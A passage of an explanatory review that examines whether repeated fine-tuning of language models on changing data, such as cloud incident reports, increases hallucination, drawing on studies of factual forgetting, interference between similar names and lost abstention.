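# Whether continued fine-tuning on evolving data makes language models hallucinate more

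## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular task or body of material. When the material keeps changing, as a company's reports of computer failures do, engineers must fine-tune the model again periodically or let it become outdated. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. In 2023, engineers at Microsoft published a version of the claim that repeated fine-tuning makes models hallucinate more often.

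*Empowering Practical Root Cause Analysis by Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced RCACopilot, a system that helps on-call engineers find the root causes of failures ("incidents") in Microsoft's cloud services. The paper gave three reasons for not simply fine-tuning a model to do this. First, a ticket's title and summary can leave out useful signals. Second, fine-tuning is costly and needs more labelled examples than the researchers had. Third, a fine-tuned GPT model is hard to keep updated as the nature and scope of incidents evolve, and "therefore such models are prone to generate more hallucinated results over time". The paper appeared in May 2023 and was presented at EuroSys, a computer systems conference, in 2024.

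The sentence appears in the introduction, where it motivates the design. It has no citation, and the paper does not return to hallucination. The experiments could not have tested the claim either. Chen and colleagues collected 653 incidents from one year of Transport, the service that delivers Microsoft's email, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 once on three quarters of them, and scored how well it sorted the rest into root-cause categories. The fine-tuned model did far worse than RCACopilot, and they attributed the gap to too little training data. Testing a claim about change over time requires at least two measurements, and they made only one. Scoring the categories also does not distinguish confident inventions from other errors.

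### Staleness or damage

The sentence can mean two things. On the staleness reading, updating is difficult, so it happens late or not at all, and a model with unchanged weights gives answers that are no longer true. On the damage reading, each round of training makes the model more likely to state falsehoods, including about things it used to get right. The two readings lead to opposite practical advice, because a stale model needs an update, while a model damaged by updates needs fewer or gentler ones.

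The wording fits staleness better. "Therefore" refers to the difficulty of updating, and "over time" most naturally refers to the calendar, not to rounds of training. The rest of the paper supports this reading. Chen and colleagues also complain that troubleshooting guides, the written instructions engineers follow during an outage, fall out of date. In their example, a monitoring page had gained a new table of errors, and the guide was not updated for a while. Their incidents also changed quickly. Of the 653, 163 (about 25%) had a root cause in a category new to the service, and a model trained only on earlier incidents has no examples of those.

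Other Microsoft work separates the two ideas more clearly. The company's blog post *Large-language models for automatic cloud incident management* (2023), from the same month, discusses the earlier fine-tuning work that RCACopilot set out to improve on. It names "staleness" as an open problem, because engineers would have to retrain the models often on the latest incidents, but does not connect retraining with hallucination. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) treats hallucination and staleness as separate problems. It attributes hallucination to the model's inability to recall the details of its training data accurately, and staleness to new knowledge that makes the old obsolete unless someone keeps fine-tuning the model. Five of its seven authors also co-wrote the RCACopilot paper. If they had meant that updating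 causes hallucination, this would have been a natural place to say so.

Two months later, Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, cited the RCACopilot paper on the drawbacks of fine-tuning but left out hallucination. The drawbacks they listed were that fine-tuning takes time and money, and that engineers have to repeat it whenever the base model or the services change.

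In *RCA Copilot*, Shan, Banka and colleagues (2025) described a different system with nearly the same name, built at Juniper Networks and Stanford rather than Microsoft. They repeated the complaints about recall, cost and obsolete knowledge, then added that continuous fine-tuning brings "significant challenges in maintaining the model's capacity to incorporate new information". This is closer to the damage reading, but it concerns how well a model keeps learning rather than whether it produces falsehoods. They offered it as an argument for their design and did not test it. Their experiments compare GPT-4 with and without worked examples in the prompt.

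Readers nonetheless often take the original claim in the damage sense, with some reason, since the wider literature does describe damage. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), regular updating is expensive and likely to cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge through training on new data. *LightHouse* (2024), a survey of hallucination, runs two ideas together in a paragraph that begins with errors from outdated information and ends with models that start to hallucinate as fine-tuning continues. The evidence for the second idea is a study by Zhai and colleagues, who fine-tuned models that handle both images and text to classify pictures. Those models began to hallucinate when training on an image dataset was prolonged, which is quite different from giving a text model a new batch of incidents every month.

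More recent papers link fine-tuning to hallucination more directly. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) treats poor fine-tuning as a separate cause of hallucination, particularly when the dataset is small and narrow. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports experiments in which learning new facts disrupted the model's knowledge of old ones. These papers support the reading that fine-tuning damages the model, but the RCACopilot paper provides no evidence for it.

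### The practice under criticism

Microsoft also did the fine-tuning that RCACopilot was meant to replace, and three people worked on both projects. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) drew on 44,340 incidents from 1,759 services. They fine-tuned four OpenAI models, the smallest with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) and the two largest with 175 billion. Each model received a ticket's title and summary as they stood when someone opened the ticket. It had to produce the root cause or, as a separate task, the mitigation, meaning the steps that got the service working again. The team ordered the tickets by date and trained only on the earlier ones, using 35,820 root causes and 5,455 mitigations.

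Fine-tuning raised the scores considerably. BLEU-4 measures how many short runs of words a generated text shares with a reference, here the engineers' account, on a scale from 0 to 100. For root causes, the best untuned model scored 2.83 and the fine-tuned Code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, scored 4.24. For mitigations, the scores were 2.18 and 6.76. Microsoft later reported average gains over untuned models, across three such measures, of 45.5% for root causes and 131.3% for mitigations. Those figures match the results for the best of five suggestions rather than the first one.

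These are large relative gains on very low scores, and shared wording is weak evidence of truth. RoBERTa, an older model with 125 million parameters, scored 4.21 on root causes while producing only 160 different answers to 2,621 incidents. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for the same task, explains that root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible symptom already described in the ticket. A model can copy A, make up B, and still score well. In one of the benchmark's cases, the model correctly identified file upload as the part that had failed but blamed a generic back-end fault, when the real cause was a load balancer configuration change. That answer is a hallucination by any ordinary standard, but BLEU-4 still gives credit for much of it.

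Ahmed and colleagues knew of this problem, so they went to the engineers who had resolved the incidents. They asked the owners of 50 recent incidents for an interview of 20 to 30 minutes, and 25 agreed. For each of the four OpenAI models, an owner picked the most relevant of five suggestions and rated it from 1 to 5. Code-davinci-002 averaged 2.56 for the correctness of its root causes and 3.16 for its mitigations. When asked how useful such models were overall, just over 70% gave a 3 or better. The published table shows 19 such ratings out of 27, although there were only 25 interviews. Several owners were impressed, one because a model had found a cause that the engineers discovered only in the postmortem.

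Code-davinci-002's root causes were rated higher for readability (3.80 on average) than for correctness (2.56). One engineer's main worry was that, given a wrong suggestion, "on-call engineers may take longer time to investigate the problem".

In this study, the team fine-tuned each model only once per experiment and did not count false statements. The results show that fine-tuning on incidents was worth doing with the models of that period, but the effect of further rounds on those models is unknown.

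### How a model takes in new material

The models in these studies go through at least two stages of training. In pre-training, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, applies much the same procedure to a far smaller set of prompts with the desired answers attached. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens, SFT lowers the quantity

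L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability the model assigns. In words, the weights shift until the given answer becomes more probable after the given prompt. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model had any grounds for that answer beforehand. Nothing in it refers to the other questions that the model could already answer, either.

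Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so Ahmed and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA of rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Removing *BA* restores the original model. While *BA* is in place, however, the model also uses *W* + *BA* to answer old questions, so freezing *W* does not by itself preserve the old answers.

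An update is one round of further training that starts from the weights the previous round produced. Suppose a team trains a model on January's incidents, changing its weights from θ₀ to θ₁. February's update starts at θ₁, trains on February's incidents and ends at θ₂, and so on through the year. Any harm from January's training is still in the weights when February's update begins, but January's incidents are no longer in the training data unless the team adds them back.

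Not every team that keeps a model current builds such a chain. *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* (2023) lists two simple options, which are to retrain the whole model from scratch on the latest text or to periodically fine-tune it on a small set of facts to add, change or delete. A compromise is to fine-tune on the old and new examples together. Engineers at Meta did this when they wanted their incident model to produce ranked lists of suspect code changes, appending the new examples to the original fine-tuning set and running SFT again (*Leveraging AI for efficient incident response*, 2024). A team that switches to a better base model also starts over at θ₀. Chains may therefore be short in practice, which affects how much weight to give an effect that appears only after many updates.

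Catastrophic forgetting is the obvious danger in a chain, because new training alters weights that earlier knowledge depends on. In its factual form, called factual forgetting, the fine-tuned model gives wrong answers to questions it answered correctly before. Forgetting in the broad sense need not produce hallucination, because a model that has lost a fact could admit that it does not know, which is not a false statement. Such an admission, or a refusal for lack of knowledge, counts as an abstention.

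Most experiments on these effects use closed-book question answering, in which the model answers from its weights alone, with no documents in the prompt. This set-up gives researchers control because they can sample a model's answers before fine-tuning and sort facts into known ones, which the model can state correctly, and unknown ones, which it never does. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* varied the share of unknown facts in the training data and found that hallucination increased as the model eventually learned them. Incident diagnosis is only partly closed-book because the ticket supplies some of the evidence, so it is uncertain how well results from short factual questions apply to it.

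### Counting hallucinations

The hallucination rate is the share of all test questions that a model answers wrongly, with abstentions counted separately. To see why the separate count matters, suppose a model takes the same 1,000-question test once before an update and once after it.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 600 | 100 | 300 | 60% | 10% |
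| After the update | 700 | 290 | 10 | 70% | 29% |

The updated model is more accurate but hallucinates almost three times as often, because it has nearly stopped abstaining. It abstains on 290 fewer questions, and gives 100 more right answers and 190 more wrong ones. A researcher who counted abstentions as errors would report that errors fell from 40% to 30%, and would conclude that the update had made the model more reliable. Some researchers instead divide wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. That rate roughly doubles, from 100 in 700 (about 14%) to 290 in 990 (about 29%), while wrong answers as a share of all questions nearly triple.

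Totals also don't show how the answers to individual questions changed. The model may have forgotten nothing, with its former abstentions turning into 100 right answers and 190 wrong ones. Or it may now get 100 questions wrong that it used to get right, while 200 former abstentions became right answers and 90 became wrong ones. Both cases produce the same table. In the first, the update has made the model overconfident. In the second, it has also destroyed knowledge, which probably calls for a different repair. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the model's answers to each question before and after the update.

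### Four kinds of question

An overall rate also depends on what the test asks about, because an update affects some kinds of question differently from others. An incident model could face at least four kinds.

The cleanest test of whether updating damages a model uses questions about old facts that still hold, such as which database a billing service has relied on for years. Staleness cannot cause errors on these questions, so a copy of the model that was never updated should do as well as ever. If the updated copy does worse, the update caused the decline.

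A model's hallucination rate can rise without any further training, simply because facts change. If a service moves from one team to another, a model that names the old owner becomes wrong even though its weights haven't changed. Updating the model should help, but replacing a fact is hard. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of the fine-tuning services that AI companies sell, found that models generalised less well from changed facts than from new ones. OpenAI's models answered only 10% of reworded questions correctly after training on renamed functions and objects in code, and scored 40% on clinical cases after training on revised medical knowledge. The suggested explanation is that the model has to replace what it had learned and also update everything that depends on it.

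Newly taught facts, such as the name of a service that went live last week, do not replace an older version. Before the update, the model can only abstain or guess when asked about them, so its hallucination rate on these questions can fall. A team that tests only these questions will see the benefit of its update but miss the side effects, which appear on other questions.

Finally, the model cannot know the answers to some questions. A new outage may have a cause that appears in no past incident, or a ticket may omit the log line needed to identify the cause. An engineer in Ahmed's study made a similar point, that not all the data reach the incident database and some of the data that do are classified. More training on old tickets does not supply the missing information. The correct response is to abstain, and any diagnosis the model offers instead adds to the hallucination rate unless it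 happens to be right.

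## How learning new facts damages facts the model already knew

The simplest case to study is a single round of fine-tuning on facts the model didn't already know. Several researchers had guessed that this would encourage hallucination, because it rewards the model for giving answers it has no basis for. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues at the Technion and Google tested this guess in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), and later studies have borrowed much of their design.

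### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The team first had to find out which facts their model already knew. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of the five sizes of Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a public dataset of short factual questions built from Wikidata, and gave each one to the model in ten different prompts, each with four worked examples of the same kind of question. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. Their procedure, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), sorts facts by which of those 170 answers are right.

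| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
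| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The border between the last two categories depends on how many answers are sampled, since a 171st might have been right. But it held up well when the team later trained models on one category at a time. None of those models got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions with answers each and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model could not learn test answers during fine-tuning. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant that the model had become worse at using what it already knew. The team measured test accuracy first at early stopping, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training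 data). They measured it again after 50 epochs, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

### When the harm appears

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At early stopping, it had learned most of the known training facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, and it scored about the same as a model trained without the unknown facts. After 50 epochs, it had learned the unknown facts too, and it scored worse than a model trained only on the known facts. The gap was wider when unknown facts made up a larger share of the training data. Models trained only on known facts barely declined over the same 50 epochs, so long training alone did not cause the damage.

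The team also trained on each category by itself, which makes the contrast starker. The figures are the percentages of test questions answered correctly.

| Trained only on | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
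| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Training on unknown facts alone lowered overall accuracy from 37.5% at early stopping to 25.8% at the end of training. Most of that loss came from the facts the model had known best. It had answered nearly all the HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping, but little more than half by the end. Training on facts the model knew only weakly also did damage, as the WeaklyKnown row shows.

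To put a size on the effect, the team fitted a linear formula to the accuracy after each epoch, across all the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation. Consider a training set that is half known and half unknown, where the model has learned all of the known half. If it has also learned a tenth of the unknown facts, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.05, or about 40.1%. If it has learned all of them, the prediction is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4%. The measured accuracy for such a set was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs, so the formula is two to three points low but gets the drop about right (3.7 points against 4.2). Because the model answered every test question in those runs, any fall in accuracy was an equal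 rise in the hallucination rate.

The damage also extended to kinds of question absent from the training data. The training sets covered 12 relations, such as where a place is or who someone's child is. A second formula, for seven other relations, had the same form but coefficients less than half as large: +3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones. For example, learning where one unfamiliar thing was located made the model worse at saying who founded another. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer without grounds.

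All of these results come from one model and from answers a few words long. Sorting the facts alone took more than 15 million queries, so the team did not repeat the work on other models.

Guy Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, did repeat it on open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and held out a third set of HighlyKnown facts to test for factual forgetting. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model got used to the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the team left the Unknown facts out of training, accuracy on the held-out facts finished at about 96%.

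Two larger models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), showed the same pattern. Their final accuracy on the held-out facts was 85–86% after the mixed training and 95–97% after training on known facts only. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell more, by 18 to 19 points in the larger models and about 21 in the small one.

WeaklyKnown facts are an exception. The small model's accuracy on them fell to 4–5% after training on known facts only, compared with about 14% after the mixed training. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on well-known facts may make weakly known ones harder to retrieve. Removing unknown facts from the training data therefore protects what a model knows well, but it may reduce accuracy on facts the model knows only weakly.

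These training sets were lists of bare facts, unlike most fine-tuning data. The same team also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and responses where facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on held-out facts followed the same pattern as before, rising from 82.1% to 86.9% and then falling to 79.5% by the fifth epoch. The final accuracy was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below the starting level, a difference of about six questions out of the 229 in the test, so a team that compared only the first and last models would have little evidence of a decline.

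### Three explanations and a test

Why should learning about one place disturb what a model knows about another? Kaplan and colleagues set out three possible answers.

The first explanation, which Gekhman's team favoured, is that the model copies the behaviour of always answering. Because training rewards an answer to every question, the model would learn a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. If so, unknown facts should do similar harm whatever they look like.

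The second possible explanation is that the weights can hold only so much, so new facts push out old ones. If so, forgetting should be spread broadly across what the model knows and should grow with the number of new facts.

According to the third account, interference, the model represents similar things in similar ways, so training it on one also changes its answers about the others. The harm should then depend on how closely the new items resemble the old ones.

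To separate these, the team invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names recombined pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the rest were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Everything else was the same for both kinds of name, including the question template and the training settings. The number of invented places ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all the new facts in every case.

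Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but by at most 4 points with random identifiers at any scale, including a million. Capacity cannot explain this difference, because both sets of a million contained the same number of facts. The losses hardly changed when the team replaced the real country names used as answers with invented names or random labels. They were 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 for identifiers.

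A further experiment varied how closely the invented places resembled real cities. The team replaced one or two tokens in each name-like place with pieces of random identifier. They measured resemblance before any fine-tuning, as the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for the invented places and those for real cities, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Each version of the experiment taught the model 10,000 facts.

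| Form of the new names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The best evidence for interference is that forgetting increased with a similarity that existed before training. Changes inside the model are also consistent with interference. The vectors for held-out subjects shifted by about 5% in the first epoch, whichever names the team used. The shift stopped there with identifiers but continued to about 11% with name-like places.

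The case against copied behaviour is less complete than the case against capacity. The experiment rules out a habit of guessing that spreads equally to all questions. But "Loc_fcfb46ee" is unlike anything in ordinary prose, so a model could in principle learn to guess only when it meets such a string. A habit that depends on what the name looks like would produce much the same numbers, including the graded ones. Copied behaviour may also reduce how often a model abstains, which these tests do not measure.

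### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of a store that returns an answer when given a key. Each subject *x*, such as Milan, has a key *k*ₓ, which is the vector the network forms on reading the name. Each possible answer *y*, such as Italy, has its own vector *u*_y. The store is a single matrix that adds up one product for every known fact:

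W = Σₓ u_f(x) kₓᵀ,

where f(x) is the stored answer for subject x. To answer a question about *x*, the model computes a score for every candidate answer,

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ,

and gives the answer with the highest score. If all the keys were at right angles to each other, looking up Milan would bring back Milan's answer and nothing else. Real keys are not at right angles, so a little of every other stored fact leaks into the result.

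Fine-tuning writes into the same matrix. Take a new fact with subject *x*ⱼ and answer *a*ⱼ, for instance that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step at learning rate η (the size of the step) changes the matrix by

ΔWⱼ = η (u_aⱼ − ūⱼ) k_xⱼᵀ,

where ūⱼ is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step raises the score of Greece for Bergadena and lowers the scores of the answers the model was inclined to give before.

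Now consider an old fact that was not part of the training, about a subject *x*ₕ such as Milan. The same step changes Milan's score for any answer *y* by

δ_y(xₕ) = η ⟨u_y, u_aⱼ − ūⱼ⟩ × ρⱼₕ, with ρⱼₕ = ⟨k_xⱼ, k_xₕ⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Everything before ρⱼₕ depends on the answers and is the same for every old subject. Milan affects the result only through ρⱼₕ, the overlap between its key and Bergadena's. As a made-up example, suppose the part before ρⱼₕ equals 0.1 for Greece. An overlap of 0.7 then raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.07, while an overlap of 0.05 raises it by only 0.005. Once Greece's score passes Italy's, the model outputs that Milan is in Greece.

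One step will rarely do that, but an update contains thousands. When *M* new facts go in, part of their combined push on Milan is systematic. It stays small and fades as the model learns the new facts. The rest behaves like random noise, and its variance is at most a constant times η²Sₕ/d, where *d* is the length of the key vectors and

Sₕ = Σⱼ ρⱼₕ² = M × (mean squared overlap with Milan).

Let *m*ₕ be Milan's margin, the lead of Italy over the next-best answer before fine-tuning. The chance of forgetting is then roughly

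Pr[forget xₕ] ≈ g( mₕ / (η √(Sₕ/d)) ),

where *g* is a function that falls as its argument grows. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a wider margin or longer vectors. Overlap counts for more than numbers do. Doubling the overlap doubles the typical size of the noise, while doubling the number of facts multiplies it by only about 1.4.

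The account fits much of what the team observed. It explains why name-like places do more damage as their number grows, why the type of answer makes so little difference, and why forgetting levels off, since each step shrinks toward zero as the model's probability for the new answer approaches 100%. A small margin would also explain the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts. In the older PaLM 2-S results, however, training on unknown facts alone lowered accuracy more on HighlyKnown questions (by about 40 points) than on MaybeKnown ones (by 16 points, from 52.9% to 36.6%). The two categories contain different mixtures of relations, which may be part of the reason, but the margin prediction is not yet established.

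Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation simplifies a lot. It holds the keys fixed during fine-tuning, although their own measurements show the keys moving. It assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that no old fact shares one of those answers, whereas the same countries came up repeatedly in the experiments. It also treats the answer vectors as pointing in random directions, and the last formula relies on a bell-curve approximation. They therefore claim only to predict which conditions will cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting will occur.

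The formula gets even some of those rankings wrong if the published similarities are used directly. A million random identifiers at a similarity of 0.45 give an *S*ₕ of about 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places at 0.71 give about 5,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused far more forgetting, but they caused less than half as much. The likely reason is that vectors inside a language model tend to share a large common component, which raises every cosine, so the overlap that matters between an identifier and a city is much smaller than 0.45. If that is right, the account still holds, but it needs a better measure of overlap than the one in the table.

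### Where in the network the damage happens

The associative memory is an abstraction, and a real model does not store its facts in a single matrix. Language models of this type alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, for example from a person's name to the place where the answer should go. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of the model's knowledge.

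Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that the damage was mainly in the feed-forward layers. They trained a small model from scratch, with 44 million parameters excluding word embeddings, on made-up biographies of 64,000 people that gave details such as birthplace, university and employer. Then they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed within the first few hundred steps, though it kept some of the old knowledge even at the low point. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new ones (replay) helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

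Throughout, the attention patterns hardly changed. The researchers then built a much simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention, and trained it on 8,192 random pairs of keys and answers. Adding new pairs reproduced the collapse. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues found that the model forgot as much when they trained only the feed-forward layers as when they trained everything.

The damage again depended on whether the facts were new to the model. Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on people who were already in its training data but whose details it recalled poorly. This caused no sudden collapse in accuracy, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

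The timing of the harm is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments. In PaLM 2-S, the harm came late, as the model learned the new facts, so early stopping worked well as a defence. In the biography model, it came first, before the model had learned much about anyone new, so early stopping would have stopped training when the harm was worst. One possible explanation is that PaLM 2-S and Qwen were also learning a question format in the first epochs, which raises accuracy and could hide an early loss. The biography model had no new format to learn. The models also differ greatly in size and training, so early stopping is not a general safeguard and needs to be checked on each model.

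Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about attention. They worked mainly with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university major and university. They used further pre-training to teach the model the facts for 2,000 of these people and left the other 1,000 unknown. After fine-tuning on unknown people, the model paid less attention to the person's name when producing the answer, and larger drops in attention came with more hallucination.

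That correlation could be a by-product of other damage, so Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. Hallucination fell substantially on the affected type of question and on a test set of real-world facts. But on the real-world questions, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though the answers improved, so attention to the name cannot be the whole mechanism. The two studies may be compatible, because attention layers receive input from the feed-forward layers, and a change in stored facts could shift attention in a large pre-trained model but not in a small one built for a single task.

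### How far the damage spreads

In the same study, learning new facts did the most damage to known facts of the same kind. Dang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on known people for all four attributes, then swapped in unknown people for one attribute at a time. Accuracy on that attribute for people the model had known before fell by more than half, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years and from 44.2% to 17.9% for universities. The other three attributes, for which the training data still contained known people, lost only a few per cent of their accuracy. Accuracy on the set of real-world questions fell proportionally more than that, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

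Larger models also forgot. With one epoch of training and a lower learning rate, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by 81% of its starting value in Qwen3-8B and by 74% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The 32-billion result is a useful check because most of the other evidence on forgetting comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

The damage depended on how the unknown facts were distributed as well as on how many there were. The team made part of one attribute's data unknown and either kept or removed the remaining known examples of that attribute. Removing them did much more harm, even when the unknown examples were few. A small batch of facts about something entirely new may therefore be riskier than its size suggests. Putting a block of known facts at the very end of training repaired much of the damage. When that block made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close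 to that of a model trained only on known facts, whereas shuffling the same data worked less well.

Dang and colleagues also asked whether the damage depends on the meaning or the wording of a question. They taught the model facts it didn't know through one reasoning question, such as whether a person's birth year is odd, and tested it on variants of that question.

| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Loss of accuracy (%) |
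|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9 |

The damage depended almost entirely on wording. It was far greater for questions that asked something else in nearly the same words than for paraphrases. This is consistent with the result for invented place names, because Bergadena is spelled like Bergamo but has no meaning in common with it. It also suggests another possible explanation for the spillover that Gekhman's team found between unrelated relations. Their questions were all short and built from templates, so shared phrasing may have caused some of the damage.

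New facts can also appear in a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. They used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, most of them odd or false, each built around one of 12 keywords. One text about hurricanes ended by linking the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on one text at a time, mixed with ordinary data, then asked it to complete unrelated sentences. After training on the hurricane text, the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but "can also be vermilion". It described sand and human skin as vermilion too. The effect was strongest on other questions about colour and much weaker on questions about jobs or countries.

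Three exposures to a text, spaced 20 training batches apart, were enough for the pattern to appear. The amount of priming could be predicted from the probability that the model gave the keyword, in its context, before training. Priming occurred when this probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that threshold. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. To test whether the keyword's unexpectedness caused the priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts with the most priming, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less unexpected. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two, and the models still learned the texts. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%.

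Nobody knows why the second trick works, and the researchers say they don't know the mechanism behind priming either. In PaLM 2, priming rose with the model's memorisation of the text, but in Gemma and Llama it did not. The priming score is the ratio of a keyword's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the test sentences. A word that goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores a hundredfold increase but will still almost never appear in an answer. The score is therefore better read as a sign of where errors may come from than as a count of false statements.

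### What overlap implies for incident data

None of these experiments used incident reports, so the following is an inference. If interference is the main cause of forgetting, a company's incident records seem prone to it. Engineers name services by convention, so the names share most of their parts. Suppose a model knows that one team owns "checkout-cache-east", and an update teaches it that another team owns the new "checkout-cache-west". The keys for the two names probably overlap heavily, so each training step on the western service also raises the probability of the wrong owner for the eastern one. Tickets add to the problem because many follow a template, and shared wording spread the damage in the experiments of Dang and colleagues.

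The margins may also be thin. Milan has usually appeared many thousands of times in a model's training data, but an internal service will have appeared only in an earlier round of fine-tuning, perhaps in a handful of tickets. If the theory is right about margins, facts about the service should be easier to overturn.

Other features of incident work could weaken the effect. The error messages and log lines in a ticket may distinguish two cases even when the service names look alike. Facts that a model carries over between services with similar names will also sometimes be correct, because such services often share an owner, dependencies and weak points. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, any carry-over between similar names was bound to be a mistake because they assigned countries to their invented places at random.

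Before running an update, an engineer could measure how similar the new service names are to the old ones in the existing model. The theory predicts that the first wrong answers will be about the old services whose names are most similar to new ones.

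## How fine-tuned models stop admitting that they do not know

An update can raise a model's hallucination rate without damaging what it knew, if the model starts answering questions on which it used to abstain. In the earlier example, the hallucination rate nearly tripled because the model had almost stopped abstaining.

### Imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions

Researchers already suspected that fine-tuning encourages models to answer when they do not know, because it rewards an answer to every question. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned this suspicion into a testable prediction that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the answers given for unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

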